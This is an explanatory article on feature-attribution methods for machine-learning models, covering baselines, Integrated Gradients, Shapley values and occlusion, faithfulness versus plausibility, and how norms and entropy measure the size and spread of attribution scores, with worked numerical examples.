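# Entropy and magnitude as measures of how inputs influence a model

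## What attribution scores are, and what it means for them to be faithful

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. They give each input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, a score for its influence on that output. People use them on image classifiers, language models and other systems whose inner workings are too complicated to read directly. Measures of magnitude describe how large the scores are. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, and several related measures describe whether a few inputs have most of the influence or many inputs share it.

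*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the attribution vector for a network F and an input x = (x_1, ..., x_n) as (a_1, ..., a_n), where a_i is the contribution of x_i to the prediction F(x). Each a_i is an attribution score. In many methods, a positive score means that x_i raised the output and a negative score means that x_i lowered it, though some methods produce only non-negative scores (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, 2022). Each vector applies to one input and one output, so a different photograph, or the label "cat" instead of "dog", gives a different vector.

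In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball and recorded the probability that the network assigned to the label "pomeranian" at each position. The probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the face was hidden and the ball was still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". An attribution vector for this photograph has one entry per position of the square, and the entries for positions over the face are large.

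For text, an attribution vector usually has one score per word. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to sort questions by the type of answer they require, and it labelled "how many townships have a population above 50?" as numeric. The words "how many" received high scores, which matches the rule a person would write by hand.

### Baselines and four ways of producing scores

Most attribution methods measure an input's contribution by comparing the model's output with what it would have been without that input. Few models accept an image with a missing pixel or a table row with a gap, so the method replaces the input with something neutral, called the baseline. For images, the baseline is often a black picture. For text, it may be a mask token (a placeholder symbol for a hidden word) or a vector of zeros in place of the word's embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent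 the word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal of its own and gives an output close to zero. An output close to zero is not enough by itself, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that it scores zero for "elephant", and attributions measured against that picture could then contain traces of the alteration.

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes by a very small amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the gradients. The method scores each pixel by the absolute value of its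 gradient (for colour images, the largest across the colour channels). It uses no baseline and needs only one backward pass through the network. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the resulting maps tend to be noisy. They also miss an input's influence wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the score, although only x could have raised the output.

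**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues designed this method to remove the blind spot. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x' to the input x, collects the gradients along the way, and multiplies their average by the distance that each input has travelled:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores add up to the change in output, F(x) − F(x'), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line comes within about 5% of the integral.

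**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to models under the name SHAP. The method starts with every input absent, adds the inputs one at a time in some order, and records how much the expected output changes when input i is added. The score of input i is the average of that change over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and a base value, which is the prediction one would make knowing none of the inputs. SHAP averages over the values that the absent inputs could take instead of using a single baseline value. The exact calculation involves every subset of the inputs, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe as generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs,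 so software estimates the values from a sample.

**Occlusion** hides part of the input, for example with a grey square, runs the model again, and subtracts the new output from the original one. A negative score means that the output rose when the part was hidden. The results depend heavily on the size of the hidden part. In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021), masking a single pixel had a negligible effect, and only larger masks gave an interpretable map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tested squares from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and found that 35 by 35 gave a good balance between sharp and smooth maps. For text, the course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7* describe removing a word and recording the drop in the output's probability. They warn that removal creates unnatural inputs, so some of the drop may reflect the strangeness of the sentence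 rather than the loss of the word.

Two simple functions show how much the methods can differ. One multiplies its inputs, and the other returns the smaller of them. Both output 1 at the points shown, and methods that need a baseline use (0, 0).

| Method | x_1 · x_2 at (1, 1) | min(x_1, x_2) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (½, ½) | (1, 0) |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
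| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Sarpong and Commey use the product as their running example, and Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the minimum; the gradient and occlusion rows follow by direct calculation. For the product, occlusion scores are twice as large as Shapley values because hiding either input removes the entire output, and occlusion attributes that full loss to each input. For the minimum, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x_1, the smaller input and so the one that limits the output, while Shapley values split the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that a preference here is "somewhat subjective".

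The baseline has just as much effect. When Sarpong and Commey move it from (0, 0) to (1, 0) for the product, the Integrated Gradients scores change from (½, ½) to (0, 1), though the model and prediction stay the same. Both vectors are correct, because each measures the change from a different baseline. In the second comparison x_1 never changes, so its score is zero. Explanations also differ outside toy functions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Both the size and the spread of an attribution vector therefore depend in part on the choice of method and baseline.

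### Faithfulness, plausibility and readability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's true reasoning process. For an attribution vector, this means roughly that the output depended on the inputs with large scores and would have been much the same without those with scores near zero.

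Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can look up a network's reasoning process and compare the scores with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers instead use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions. Many of these tests remove inputs and check whether the output changes as the scores would predict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this into a two-part definition. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the altered inputs that those interventions produce. The second condition addresses the problem of testing a model on unnatural sentences unlike its training data, but a model trained only on intact text would fail it whenever the test deletes words. Existing tests can also disagree,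 so a claim that an explanation is faithful means little unless we know which test it passed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes cases in which two criteria rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so there will always be some input on which it differs from the model. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs. Scores shown as a heat map over the input have a further problem, because they are usually justified by assuming that the parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption fails for the product x_1 · x_2, where neither input has any effect while the other is zero, and no pair of numbers can fully express that dependence.

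An explanation is plausible if it matches what a person expects and so convinces them. It can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. The question classifier provides an example of an implausible explanation that may well be faithful. For "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?" the network correctly predicted a yes/no answer, and the attributions picked out "charles" as a trigger. No person would accept a first name as a reason for that label. Sundararajan and colleagues took it as a sign that the network had learned an undesirable correlation, which someone debugging the network needs to know.

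For the opposite case, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, because sensible-looking ones would accompany correct answers, but they would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should not be part of a test of faithfulness. Faithfulness matters most when someone acts on the explanation. In their view, perhaps the worst case is a judge who reads a persuasive but unfaithful account of why a model predicts reoffending.

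Experiments on training support the same conclusion. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies models trained with constraints on their explanations, in a controlled setting with shortcuts, which are features that predict the label but aren't what the label is about. Models with more plausible explanations did not necessarily rely less on the shortcuts, and models that behaved better did not necessarily have more plausible explanations.

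Readability is whether a person can understand the explanation. Subhash and colleagues call it "complexity" or "compactness", describe it as the cognitive effort an explanation demands, and note that the formulas for it measure various notions of size. How much effort is acceptable depends on the reader. A loan applicant wants a short list of things to change, while a scientist studying protein interactions may be happy to work through a long one to avoid missing anything. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) measure complexity by entropy. They observe that an explanation that uses every input may be faithful but too difficult to understand, especially when there are many inputs. If a model relies a little on each of 500 words, a faithful attribution vector has 500 entries that matter, and shortening it makes it easier to read but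 leaves out part of what the model did.

### How much, and over how many

Three invented attribution vectors, each for a model with four inputs, separate size from spread:

- A = (8, 1, 1, 0)
- B = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0)
- C = (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5)

Each score in B is one tenth of the corresponding score in A, so the inputs have the same order and proportions. Two heat maps, each scaled to its own maximum, would look identical, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the influence in A is ten times as large. If the scores come from a method with completeness, such as Integrated Gradients, the output for A is 10 units above its baseline output, and the output for B is only 1 unit above.

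A and C both add up to 10, so the total alone cannot distinguish them. In A, the first input accounts for 8 of the 10 units and the last for none, while in C all four inputs account for equal shares.

An attribution vector can be described by how much influence the inputs have and how many of them it is spread over. These two properties don't determine whether the vector is faithful. Suppose A and C are rival explanations of the same prediction. A is easier to put into words because it assigns most of the influence to one input. But if the model in fact relied equally on all four inputs, C is the faithful explanation, and we couldn't tell this from the eight scores alone.

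## Measuring importance by the size of the scores

Several measures describe how large the scores in an attribution vector (a_1, ..., a_d) are. The simplest is the absolute score of one input, |a_i|. Sorting the inputs by absolute score gives each one a rank, and the largest absolute score is the maximum. L1 is the sum of all the absolute scores, and the mean absolute score is that sum divided by the number of inputs, d. L2, also called the Euclidean norm, squares the scores, adds the squares and takes the square root:

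L1 = |a_1| + ... + |a_d|

L2 = √(a_1² + ... + a_d²)

For the three vectors A = (8, 1, 1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0) and C = (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), the measures are:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| L1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| L2 | 8.12 | 0.81 | 5 |
| Mean absolute score | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Every measure in the table is ten times as large for A as for B. Ranks contain no information about size, so (3.0, 2.9, 2.9, 2.8) has the same ranks as A and B. Some faithfulness tests use only the ranks, but *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which also uses the sizes.

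Adding inputs that do very little lowers the mean but not the maximum. If we add 96 inputs with scores of zero to A, the mean falls from 2.5 to 0.1, while the maximum stays at 8 and L1 stays at 10. *GBC* (Yang, Alrabah and colleagues, 2026) compares the mean and the maximum in systems where several language models work together on a task. Its method uses gradients to estimate which model's text most influenced an error, then rewrites the models' instructions accordingly. On 100 dialogues about hotels, trains and similar services, a system built on Llama-3.3-70B had a success score of 57 before any rewriting. After rewriting, it scored 54 using the maximum gradient size over the words of a text, and 7 using the mean. With Qwen-3-32B, the choice made almost no difference (95 and 94).

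### Signed sums and absolute sums

Completeness depends on the signs of the scores, unlike any of these measures. Integrated Gradients has this property because each small step from the baseline to the input changes the output by the sum, over all inputs, of the gradient times the distance that input moved. Adding up the steps gives the full change, F(x) − F(x'). Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness especially desirable when people use the output as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label.

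*DeltaTrace* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It replaces selected words of a prompt with an end-of-text marker, measures how much the model's score for a fixed response changes, and divides that difference among the words. The signed contributions add up to the measured difference, so we can also sum them over a sentence or passage and interpret the total the same way.

A signed sum can be zero even when the inputs had a lot of influence. Take F = 5x_1 − 5x_2, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 0 at both points, and Integrated Gradients gives the scores (5, −5). Their signed sum is 0, as completeness requires, but L1 is 10. For any method with completeness, L1 is at least the size of the change in output, and the two are equal only when no two scores have opposite signs. A and C have no negative scores, so their L1 of 10 equals the change in output.

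Studies differ in whether they take absolute values before or after averaging signed scores. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, measure how much each step of a model's written reasoning influences later steps. They take absolute values before averaging over the words in a step, because positive and negative scores could otherwise cancel. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) averages the signed scores over participants first and then takes absolute values. A brain measurement that scores 5 for half of the participants and −5 for the other half therefore gets 0, whereas it would get 5 if absolute values were taken first.

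Another option is to set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to one. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) does this on the grounds that researchers generally consider negative attributions unreliable. This turns (5, −5) into (1, 0), while absolute values would give (½, ½).

Gradients and occlusion don't satisfy completeness, so we can't interpret the L1 norm of their scores as an amount of output. The norm can be too small for gradients, which miss influence where the output has levelled off, and too large for occlusion, as with the product x_1 · x_2.

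### What sets the scale

The scale of the attribution scores depends, first, on which output is being explained. A classifier usually computes a raw number for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Integrated Gradients is linear in the model, so multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 makes the attribution scores for those logits ten times as large, even though the network still picks the same label every time.

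The choice between logits and probabilities can also change which example seems to have the larger influence. Suppose a model adds two inputs to get a logit and converts it into a probability with the logistic function. The baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5.

| Input | Scores for the logit | Scores for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0.249, 0.249) |
| (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (0.250, 0.250) |

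L1 doubles on the logit scale but barely changes on the probability scale, because the probability at (3, 3) is already 0.998. Both results are correct, so a study that reports "influence doubled" needs to state which output it used.

For language models, the output is often the log probability of a text, which is a sum over its tokens (words or parts of words). Longer texts therefore tend to have log probabilities that are larger in magnitude and change more. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) removes this effect by dividing the log probability by the number of tokens before computing and summarising scores.

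The baseline matters just as much. Modarres, Louie and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*, trained a network to predict whether applicants for home-equity credit would fall behind on payments. Credit data has no obvious equivalent of a black image, so they considered three baselines. The network gave a risk of 0.50 to an applicant on its decision boundary, 0.59 to the average applicant and 1.00 to someone with no credit history. For an applicant with a risk of 0.80, complete scores would therefore add up to 0.30, 0.21 or −0.20. When they varied the baseline at random, it could affect an explanation as much as the applicant's profile did. Restricting the baselines to applicants on the decision boundary reduced the variation considerably.

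The scale of a gradient also depends on the units of the input. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) proves that gradients are the only scores that, when multiplied by a small change in an input, give approximately the change in the output. A gradient is therefore an amount of output per unit of input. If a predicted risk rises by 0.01 for every extra $1,000 of debt, the gradient is 0.01 when debt is measured in thousands of dollars and 0.00001 when it is measured in dollars. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the input's distance from the baseline, so the units cancel. For a debt $20,000 above the baseline, the score is 0.2 in both cases.

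### Which sizes we can compare

Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give scores in units of the output, so we can compare the scores within one attribution vector even if one input is an age and another is a debt. Comparing gradients makes sense only if the inputs share a unit, as pixels do.

Sizes are comparable across examples when the model, output, method and baseline stay the same. Under those conditions, the inputs in A had ten times as much influence as those in B. The inputs must also be of the same kind. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state whether they scored pixels, larger regions, tokens or words, because scores for different units aren't directly comparable unless we know how one maps onto the other. Similarly, researchers working with tables often split a category such as occupation into several yes-or-no columns, and *Brain-Behavior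 Modeling* notes that the combined size can depend on the number of columns.

Comparing the sizes of scores across methods rarely works. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on image classifiers, describes the methods' outputs as on "vastly different numerical scales". Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that a disagreement between two methods tells us about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline and the other choices that define an attribution. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects differences in those choices.

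Scores are hard to compare across models because, as we saw with logits, one network may produce larger numbers than another. *Brain-Behavior Modeling* warns that its aggregated scores are not comparable effect sizes across models. Scores are easier to compare between two classifiers that both output probabilities, provided that they also give similar outputs for the same baseline.

Researchers sometimes compare scores with effects they have measured by intervening on the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes correlation, which shows whether larger scores go with larger effects, from the average absolute difference, which shows whether the scores have the right size. Suppose the scores of one component on four examples are 8, 1, 1 and 0, and the measured effects are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The correlation is perfect, but the average absolute difference is 2.25, almost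 three times the largest effect. If the scores and effects are not naturally on the same scale, the paper suggests normalised or rank-based measures.

There are several ways to normalise:

- **Shares** divide each absolute score by L1. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) normalises absolute SHAP scores across inputs to compare them with a different importance measure that is always positive.
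- **Min-max scaling** moves the smallest absolute score to 0 and the largest to 1, as in *Does Explainability Transfer?*
- **Standardising** subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which is one of the options in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025).

Each of these removes the factor of ten between A and B. Min-max scaling and standardising also fail for C because its scores are all equal, which makes both formulas divide by zero. Normalised scores are useful for comparing patterns, but on their own they can't support a claim about how much influence the inputs had.

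### How L2 and the maximum mix size with spread

L1 measures only size. It doesn't change when influence moves from one input to another, so it can't distinguish A from C.

L2 can, but it mixes size with spread. Each absolute score is the input's share p_i times L1, so

L2 = L1 × √(p_1² + ... + p_d²)

The square root is 1 when one input has all the influence and falls to 1/√d when all inputs have equal influence. With four inputs and an L1 of 10, L2 therefore ranges from 5 to 10. C has an L2 of 5, and A has an L2 of 8.12. A vector with four scores of 4.06 also has an L2 of 8.12, but its L1 is about 16.2. Without L1, we can't tell whether a large L2 comes from more influence or from more concentrated influence. The maximum has the same problem, since it is L1 times the largest share.

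The word "size" is somewhat confusing here because the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) uses it for an explanation's complexity in its catalogue of measures for evaluating explanations. For attribution, this means roughly how many inputs are relevant. The catalogue lists norms among the ways to measure this. A norm can stand in for a count if every score is 0 or 1, but it is misleading for A and C. C has more influential inputs, yet its L1 norm is no larger than A's and its L2 norm is smaller.

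### Counting inputs above a threshold

A more direct way to find out how many inputs matter is to count those whose absolute score exceeds a threshold. The result depends on the scale unless we normalise first:

| Inputs counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Share above 0.05 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Share above 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Share above 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold on the raw scores, A seems to have three influential inputs and B only one, though their scores are in the same proportions. Converting the scores to shares removes that difference, but the threshold is still arbitrary. C has more influential inputs than A or B at a threshold of 0.2, but none at 0.3. A suitable threshold also depends on the number of inputs, because 500 equally influential words have shares of only 0.002 each.

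Thresholds cause similar trouble when researchers use them to turn a heat map into a region and check how well the region overlaps the object in the picture. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) reports that the choice of a single threshold can alter the rankings of methods by over 200 percentage points. Integrated Gradients, which gives concentrated maps with high scores, does best at low thresholds. LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input, gives more diffuse maps and does better at high thresholds. The paper proposes measuring the overlap at every threshold and using the area under the resulting curve.

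*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* instead lets the model's behaviour determine the cut-off. One of its procedures looks for the smallest set of top-scoring inputs that is enough to preserve the original prediction, and records the sum of their absolute scores.

### Importance over a whole dataset

The measures so far describe one prediction. To describe a model's behaviour over a dataset, people commonly average the absolute Shapley value of one input over many examples. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, define this as the expected value of |φ_i(x)|, where φ_i(x) is the Shapley value of input i for an example x from the data. With n examples, it is

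(|φ_i(x⁽¹⁾)| + ... + |φ_i(x⁽ⁿ⁾)|) / n

This differs from the mean absolute score defined earlier, which averages over the inputs of a single example. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) is a typical application. It calculates the mean absolute Shapley value of each chemical property for three models, using data kept out of training. It then combines the models' rankings into a consensus ranking, which avoids comparing raw sizes across models.

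Averaging over examples is necessary because the score for one example may be unrepresentative. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses the function cos(2πx_1) + sin(2πx_2), with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1. The Shapley value of x_1 is cos(2πx_1), which is zero at x_1 = ¼ even though the function depends on x_1. Its mean absolute value over the whole range is about 0.64. *InstaSHAP* instead uses the variance of the Shapley value over the inputs, which is 0.5 here.

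The average doesn't show how an input's scores vary across examples. An input that scores 10 on one example and 0 on 99 others has the same mean absolute value, 0.1, as an input that scores 0.1 on all 100. *φ-Table* (2025) criticises the usual ranking by size for omitting the effects' direction, uncertainty, stability and fidelity to the model.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) fills some of these gaps by reporting other statistics next to the mean absolute value. One is the correlation between an input's value and its Shapley value, which shows direction. Another is the harmonic mean of the input's rank across examples, which gives extra weight to high ranks. An input that ranks first on one example and tenth on another has a harmonic mean rank of about 1.8 and an ordinary average of 5.5.

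People also use the mean absolute Shapley value to decide which inputs to drop from a model, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this can remove an input the function depends on. They constructed a function of two inputs with data that lies only on a ring. The first input's Shapley value is zero everywhere on the ring, so its mean absolute value is also zero, even though the function's values on the ring depend on that input. This can happen because the usual calculation combines input values from different examples and runs the model on points outside the ring. One can choose the function's values at those points to cancel the input's effect.

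To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating and averaging the Shapley values, which produces the unusual combinations that the original average left out. They prove that if an input's average on the shuffled data is small, removing that input has little effect on the predictions. The result also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of estimating Shapley values. A large average is harder to interpret, because the model may depend on the input only for combinations that never occur in the real data.

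## Entropy as a measure of how widely influence is spread

Attribution entropy measures how widely influence is spread across the inputs. It is low when a few inputs have most of the influence and high when many inputs have similar amounts. It does not measure how large the scores in the attribution vector are, which is all that L1 measures. Unlike a count of influential inputs, it needs no threshold.

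### From scores to an effective number of inputs

The calculation starts from the shares, p_i = |a_i| / L1. Because they use absolute values, an input that lowers the output counts as much as one that raises it. The shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, just as probabilities do, so we can calculate their Shannon entropy:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + ... + p_d ln p_d)

For A = (8, 1, 1, 0), L1 is 10 and the shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The first input contributes −0.8 × ln 0.8 = 0.179, and the next two contribute −0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.230 each. For the last input, ln 0 is undefined, but p ln p approaches 0 as p approaches 0, so the usual convention is to count this term as 0. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) states this convention. The total is 0.639.

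If an input is drawn at random with probability equal to its share, −ln p_i measures how surprising it is to draw input i. This surprise is close to 0 for an input that is drawn almost every time and large for one that is rarely drawn. The entropy is the average surprise. In A, most draws give the first input, so the average is low. In C = (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), every input has a share of 0.25, so every draw is equally surprising and H = ln 4 = 1.386.

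These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and A has an entropy of 0.922 bits. A paper that reports an entropy of 0.9 therefore needs to state the unit.

An entropy of 0.639 is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers often convert it to a normalised entropy or an effective number of inputs. Normalised entropy is H divided by ln d, the maximum entropy for d inputs. The effective number of inputs is exp(H).

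| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.25 each |
| Entropy H (nats) | 0.639 | 0.639 | 1.386 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.461 | 0.461 | 1 |
| Effective number of inputs | 1.89 | 1.89 | 4 |

The effective number is easiest to understand when k inputs have equal influence and the others have none. Each of the k inputs then has a share of 1/k, so H = ln k and exp(H) = k. With unequal shares, the result usually falls between whole numbers. A has three inputs with non-zero scores, but two of them have little influence, so its effective number is 1.89. This means that the entropy is slightly lower than it would be for two equally influential inputs, not that two particular inputs matter.

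*Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) uses this conversion for a model of how risky people find driving situations. It calculates Shapley values for every input ten times per second during each driving event, then calculates the entropy of their absolute shares in bits. It reports 2^H as the "effective number of contributing cues", along with the largest share at each moment. For A, 2^0.922 is again 1.89, because the base of the logarithm doesn't matter as long as the power uses the same base.

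### Properties that follow from the formula

Multiplying every score by the same non-zero number c leaves every share unchanged, because |c| appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

|c a_i| / (|c a_1| + ... + |c a_d|) = |a_i| / (|a_1| + ... + |a_d|) = p_i

This is why A and B = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0) have the same entropy even though the scores in A are ten times as large. Changing the sign of a score doesn't change the entropy either, because the calculation uses absolute values.

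The order of the scores doesn't affect entropy, because reordering them only reorders the terms of a sum. A and (0, 1, 8, 1) therefore have the same entropy. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues list this property among their reasons for using entropy in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), where they measure the entropy of the contributions of a network's neurons instead of its inputs.

H reaches its minimum of 0 only when one input has all the influence. No term −p_i ln p_i can be negative, and a term is zero only if the share p_i is 0 or 1.

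The maximum is ln d. To prove this, we can use the fact that ln t is never greater than t − 1 and equals it only at t = 1. Since the shares add up to 1, we can write ln d as the sum of p_i ln d and subtract it from H. Summing over the inputs with non-zero shares gives

H − ln d = Σ p_i ln(1 / (d p_i)) ≤ Σ p_i (1 / (d p_i) − 1) = Σ (1/d − p_i) ≤ 0

The last step holds because the shares add up to 1, and there are at most d terms of 1/d, which add up to at most 1. H equals ln d only if every share is 1/d, as in C.

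Between these extremes, moving influence from a less influential input to a more influential one always lowers the entropy. If we move 1 unit in A from the second input to the first, we get (9, 0, 1, 0). L1 is still 10, but H falls from 0.639 to 0.325 and the effective number from 1.89 to 1.38.

Adding inputs with scores of zero changes neither H nor the effective number, but it lowers the normalised entropy because ln d grows. If a model relies equally on 10 words and ignores the rest, the normalised entropy is 0.77 in a text of 20 words and 0.37 in a text of 500 words, while the effective number is 10 in both. Normalised entropy is therefore suitable for measuring how close the influence is to an even spread over the available inputs, and the effective number for measuring how many inputs have influence.

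Raw entropy can mislead when the number of inputs varies. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses raw entropy and notes that it ranges from 0 to the natural logarithm of the number of columns. An entropy of 1.386 is the maximum for a table with 4 columns but only 41% of the maximum for one with 30. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, normalises entropy so that samples with different numbers of input groups are comparable. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* does the same for models with different numbers of layers.

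For images, normalised entropy can make large differences look small. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, so normalised entropies of 0.998 and 0.875 correspond to effective numbers of about 49,000 and 13,000 pixels.

### From the entropy of a picture to the entropy of shares

Samek, Binder and colleagues used entropy early on to evaluate attributions in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015; journal version 2016), but they measured something other than how widely influence is spread. Their main test replaced regions of an image with random values, starting with the highest-scoring regions, and recorded how quickly the classifier's output fell. They added complexity as an auxiliary criterion, arguing that a good heatmap highlights the relevant parts of the image and nothing else, so it should be "as sparse and non-random as possible".

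Samek and colleagues measured a heatmap's complexity by its compressed file size and its image entropy. They compared gradients, deconvolution (which maps a network's activations back to pixels) and layer-wise relevance propagation (which divides the output among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels). On ImageNet photographs, the average JPEG file was 22 KB for gradients, 18 KB for deconvolution and 13 KB for relevance propagation, which also had the lowest image entropy. But they warned that the evidence for a label doesn't have to be in one place, because overall image statistics can also help a classifier.

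They calculated image entropy with a MATLAB function. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, defines it as −sum(p log₂ p), where p contains the normalised counts from the image's histogram. Each p is therefore the fraction of pixels with a particular grey level, not one pixel's share of influence.

The two entropies can rank the same heatmaps in opposite orders. Suppose A and C are drawn as four-pixel pictures. All four pixels in C have the same grey level, so its histogram has a single bar and an entropy of 0, the minimum. Its attribution entropy is 2 bits, the maximum. A has one pixel at grey level 8, two at 1 and one at 0, which gives a histogram entropy of 1.5 bits and an attribution entropy of 0.922 bits. A is therefore more complex than C by histogram entropy but less complex by attribution entropy. The measures are more likely to agree on a large picture with a few bright pixels on a uniformly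 dark background, because both are then low relative to their maximum.

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) calculated both entropies for six attribution methods on six image classifiers. Two of the methods were SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and Guided Integrated Gradients, which chooses a path from the baseline that avoids large gradients. On every classifier, Guided Integrated Gradients had the lower histogram entropy (4.5 to 4.7 bits, against 6.0 to 6.8 for SmoothGrad) but the higher normalised entropy of shares. On the ResNet101 classifier, for example, its normalised entropy was 0.9980, against 0.9968 for SmoothGrad.

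The second comparison differs slightly from the definition of attribution entropy above, because Myana and colleagues calculated the shares from the brightness of an 8-bit picture of the heatmap instead of the raw scores. If the picture shows a score of zero as mid-grey, a pixel with no influence still has a considerable share. This could explain why four of the six methods had normalised entropies above 0.996 on every classifier.

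Bhatt and colleagues (2020) wanted explanations to have high faithfulness, low complexity and low sensitivity. Low sensitivity means that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. They call each input's share its "fractional contribution" and define complexity as the entropy H of these contributions, using the formula above.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that an explanation should use few inputs because people can't process a lot of information at once. They also draw on philosophers of science who have argued for minimal explanations that contain only relevant and representative features. By Bhatt and colleagues' definition of complexity, the simplest explanation assigns all the influence to one input, and the most complex one assigns equal amounts to every input.

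The argument supports explanations with few inputs, but it doesn't show that entropy in particular is the way to measure them. Someone who can keep only three inputs in mind might care more about how much influence the top three have. Entropy also doesn't depend on how familiar or meaningful the inputs are to the reader. Three technical measurements and three everyday words can have the same entropy, though most people would find the words easier to understand.

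Others have since used the same formula under different names. *TriGuard* (2025) applies it to Integrated Gradients and calls it "attribution entropy", describing low values as potentially more interpretable and high values as diffuse or noisy. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) uses it to measure the compactness of uncertainty attributions, which score how much each input influences a model's uncertainty. The DFKI catalogue lists Samek and colleagues and Bhatt and colleagues as examples of using entropy to measure an explanation's size, although the former used grey levels and the latter used shares.

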